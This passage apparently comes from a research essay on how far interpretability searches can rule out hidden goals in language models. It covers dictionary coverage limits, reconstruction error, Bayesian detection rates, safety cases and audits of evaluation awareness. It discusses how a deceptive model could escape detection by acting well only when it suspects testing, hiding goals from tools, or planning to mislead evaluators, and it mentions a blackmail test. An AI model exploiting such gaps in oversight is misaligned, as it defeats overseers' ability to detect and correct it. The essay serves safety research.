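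For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, the researchers found that whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often it appeared in the training text. A dictionary with N features in use was more likely than not to have a feature for a concept that appeared at least once in about N tokens. For the largest dictionary, with about 12 million features in use, the threshold was about one mention in 12 million tokens. The researchers expected that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would require about a billion features in use.

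That is 83 times as many as they had. If the training text also had to grow in proportion, as they suggest it might, the computing power needed would rise about 7,000-fold (83 × 83) unless the method improved. They think finding every feature in every layer this way would take much more computing power than training the model itself.

A hidden goal could easily be below the threshold. The text used to train these dictionaries included no conversations in the format that developers use to train a model to be an assistant, so a goal that arose during that training might hardly ever be active on this text. Developers could add such conversations, but a goal with an unusual trigger would rarely be active in them either.

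A concept that lacks its own feature can still be represented by a combination of other features. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City. A plan to mislead a safety evaluator would probably involve common concepts that have features, such as tests, reports and lying. An auditor could notice those features active together while the model carries out the plan, but searching the labels for something suspicious would not help, because each label describes an ordinary concept.

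### What the unexplained part could hold

The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries leave up to 35% of the activation variance unexplained, and the natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained leave 20% to 40%. At least for sparse autoencoders, the remainder doesn't look like mere noise, which auditors could ignore.

In a 2024 post, *SAE Reconstruction Errors Are (Empirically) Pathological*, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 with their reconstructions. This changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as moving the activations the same distance in a random direction. Either the dictionaries leave out things the model uses, or they introduce errors that disturb it more than random ones would. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Joshua Engels and colleagues found that larger dictionaries mostly do poorly on the same text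 as smaller ones. This suggests that larger dictionaries alone won't eliminate the reconstruction error.

Explained variance is also an average over a lot of text, so rare events barely affect it. Suppose a goal is active on one token in a million and accounts for half of the activation's variance there. A tool that missed the goal completely would score 69.99995% instead of 70%. Even a tool that explained 99.9% of the variance could miss 2,000 such goals.

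A goal could also make up only a small part of the activation whenever it is active. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so an average direction accounts for about 0.04% of the variance. If 30% of the variance is unexplained, that share could contain nearly 700 such directions.

None of this is evidence that the remainder contains a goal. Neel Nanda guesses that important abilities, including deception, belong to the clean and interpretable part of a model, though he says he can't be sure. A goal that shaped much of a model's behaviour would be active often, so a dictionary would be more likely to include it. The remainder is most worrying for goals that matter only rarely, which ordinary behavioural tests are also likely to miss.

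### How much an empty search lowers the probability

Let p be the probability that the model has a hidden goal before anyone searches, and let d be the detection rate, the chance that the search finds a goal if there is one. If the search never raises a false alarm, Bayes' rule gives

P(goal | nothing found) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose 10% of models have a hidden goal (p) and the search detects 60% of those (d). Of 1,000 models, 100 would have a hidden goal, and the search would miss 40 of them. It would also find nothing in the 900 clean models. So 40 of the 940 models in which it found nothing, or about 4%, would have a hidden goal.

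The table keeps the invented prior of 10% and varies the detection rate. An auditing agent with a natural language autoencoder but no training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs on its one planted goal, close to the detection rate in the first row. The second row is a rough guess for a search of labels, assuming that the dictionary has a feature for the goal 60% of the time, as with the London boroughs, and that the search finds 68% of those features, as it would if every bad label made it miss the feature.

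| Detection rate | Probability of a hidden goal after an empty search |
|---|---|
| 13% | 8.8% |
| 41% | 6.2% |
| 60% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

People will disagree about the prior, and it makes a large difference. Someone who starts with a 50% probability of a hidden goal would still be at 29% after a search with a 60% detection rate finds nothing. People can still agree on the strength of the evidence, because finding nothing in this search multiplies the odds of a hidden goal by 0.4 whatever the prior. False alarms weaken the evidence, because the search then finds nothing in fewer clean models. If it wrongly flagged 30% of clean models, the 4.3% in the table would become 6%.

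The detection rate is harder to agree on because researchers have measured it only for goals they planted, and it varied a lot with the tool, the model and the method of planting. Suppose auditors detected 60% of planted goals, but thought the rate for other goals was equally likely to be 60% or 10%. They should use the average, 35%, and an empty search would then lower their probability that a hidden goal exists from 10% to 6.7%. A model might also come to hide its goals from such tools, which would lower the detection rate further.

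Repeating the search may not help much either. A detection rate of 60% could mean that each search has a 60% chance of finding any given goal. Three empty searches would then lower the probability that a goal exists from 10% to 0.7%. But it could also mean that the tool always finds 60% of goals and never finds the rest, perhaps because their features are missing from the dictionary. In that case the probability would fall to 4.3% after the first empty search and stay there however many times the auditors repeated it.

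### Nanda's case against relying on interpretability

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a 2025 post written partly in response to Amodei's essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Nanda explains why he no longer thinks that interpretability might be the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards. He rejects the argument that a deceptive model can say whatever people want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes, so only looking inside can settle whether it is deceptive.

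Nanda accepts that behavioural tests have deep flaws, but he objects that people who point these out often assume interpretability has no equally deep ones. The tools miss things, and researchers have no ground truth to check their explanations against. Models also seem to contain a long tail of odd rules of thumb and special cases alongside the parts researchers understand. He asks whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough to rule out deception. He is more hopeful that interpretability could demonstrate misalignment, but thinks that failing to find any "tells us little".

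That is fair for a search with a detection rate of 13%, but somewhat too strong for one with a rate of 60%, where finding nothing cuts the odds by more than half. His main conclusion doesn't depend on this point, because by high reliability he means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and no search of a model's internals comes close to that. He also says that he is forecasting the progress of human researchers, and that he can't predict what large numbers of advanced AI systems might achieve.

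He still wants developers to use interpretability as one layer among several. An unreliable method is useful if it tends to fail in different cases from the others. Suppose a search of the internals misses 40% of hidden goals and a set of behavioural tests misses 50%. If the misses are independent, the two together miss 20%, and finding nothing with either lowers the probability of a hidden goal from 10% to about 2%. If the behavioural tests miss every goal that the internal search misses, the probability stays at 4.3%, the same as after the internal search alone. Auditors therefore need to know how much the misses overlap as well as how often each method fails.

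Some detection rates are already much higher than the ones in these examples. According to Seth and Sankarapu, probes in one study caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses in realistic scenarios, with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. When a reader of Nanda's post raised similar figures, Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar situations in new generations of models. The detection rates also apply only to deceptive responses, and a model with a hidden goal may not produce any if it behaves honestly throughout an audit.

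### Internal evidence in safety cases

Developers may have to argue that something is absent from a model whether or not they have good evidence that it is. In a May 2026 position paper, Seth and Sankarapu review 21 laws, guidelines and other governance instruments, and argue that such instruments increasingly require evidence that a model lacks hidden objectives. They call a safety claim fragile, even if it is true, when an independent party can't reproduce the check or when the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim.

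They think behavioural tests are good enough for many claims, such as that a model's bias is within a limit or that it has an ability. They argue that neither behavioural tests nor today's interpretability is enough for claims about hidden goals. One objection is that regulators approve aircraft without proving that nothing can go wrong. They reply that engineers understand how aircraft fail and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft will meet, while nobody has similar limits for advanced AI.

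Their remedy is a trial in which developers support a specific claim with three kinds of internal evidence. To support the claim that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons, developers would have to show that a probe detects such requests, that removing certain components makes refusals much less common, and, by comparing the model before and after safety training, that the mechanism appeared during that training. Outside verifiers would repeat the work on secure hardware, judge it against minimum scores set in advance, and publish the result even if the claim failed.

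This would be an improvement for claims about refusals. But the trial is limited to claims that verifiers can settle on a set of test cases, and "the model has no hidden goal" can't be settled that way. The method can show that a safety mechanism exists and works in the tested situations, but not that no other mechanism ever overrides it. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge a related danger, that technical-looking evidence could make a weak claim seem stronger than it is. They hope that agreement among the three kinds of evidence will reduce this danger.

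Anthropic used internal evidence more modestly when it audited its 2026 models before release. For Claude Opus 4.6, the auditors used natural language autoencoders to investigate particular oddities, such as the Russian replies and the ignored tool result. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes the case of the forbidden macro. These investigations tried to explain something that someone had already noticed, so they didn't depend on complete coverage.

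Internal evidence can also make a negative result from a behavioural test more convincing. In the Opus 4.6 audit, Anthropic ran nine alignment tests while steering the model away from representations of being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later measured evaluation awareness in the transcripts. In six of the tests it was close to zero even without steering, and in the other three it fell steadily as the steering grew stronger. If a model behaves equally well when it shows fewer signs of suspecting a test, its good behaviour is less likely to be an act. However, the measure also misses some cases, as the blackmail test showed.

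A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, can also avoid the absence claim. Developers can limit what the model can do and argue that these limits would hold even if it had a hidden goal. Seth and Sankarapu point out that this answers a different question. The argument depends on how well the limits work, but it doesn't require proof that the model's internals are harmless.

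### What would justify a stronger claim

A developer would need a detection rate of about 99.1% for one search that finds nothing to lower the probability that a model has a hidden goal from 10% to 0.1%. Researchers would have to search about 330 models with planted goals, and find the goal in every one, to establish that rate with 95% confidence. AuditBench has 56 models, and its agents missed most of the planted behaviours in most settings. The planted goals would also have to resemble goals that arise naturally, including ones that rarely matter, and the search would have to find nothing in clean models.

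One reader of Nanda's post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part. A goal in the remaining 0.1% would then have no effect, so nobody would have to find it. With today's methods, this would make the model perform much worse. When Leo Gao's group at OpenAI passed GPT-4's activations through its dictionary of 16 million features, the model's performance fell to that of one trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

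Nanda replied that the idea could help if it were feasible, but he doubted that the part that was kept would be understood. A feature's exact strength might carry information that isn't in its label, and many rules that make sense separately might combine into something that nobody expects. Another reader argued that the best explanations so far account for perhaps 20% to 50% of the tiny parts of a model that they try to explain.

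Any negative result would also apply only to the version of the model the auditors searched. If a model kept learning while in use, it could acquire a goal after a perfect audit. Nanda expects that a little further training wouldn't break the tools, and that developers could rebuild them after more. Developers would also have to repeat the search.

Mathematical proof would be stronger evidence than any search. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, researchers used their understanding of 151 small transformers to prove minimum levels of accuracy. The models' only task was to find the largest number in a short list. A proof of this kind has to allow for the most damage that the parts nobody understands could do to accuracy, which is hard even for toy models. In a talk on the same approach, *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, Jason Gross names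 unstructured noise as the remaining bottleneck. To prove that a large language model has no hidden goal, researchers would also need a mathematical definition of a hidden goal.
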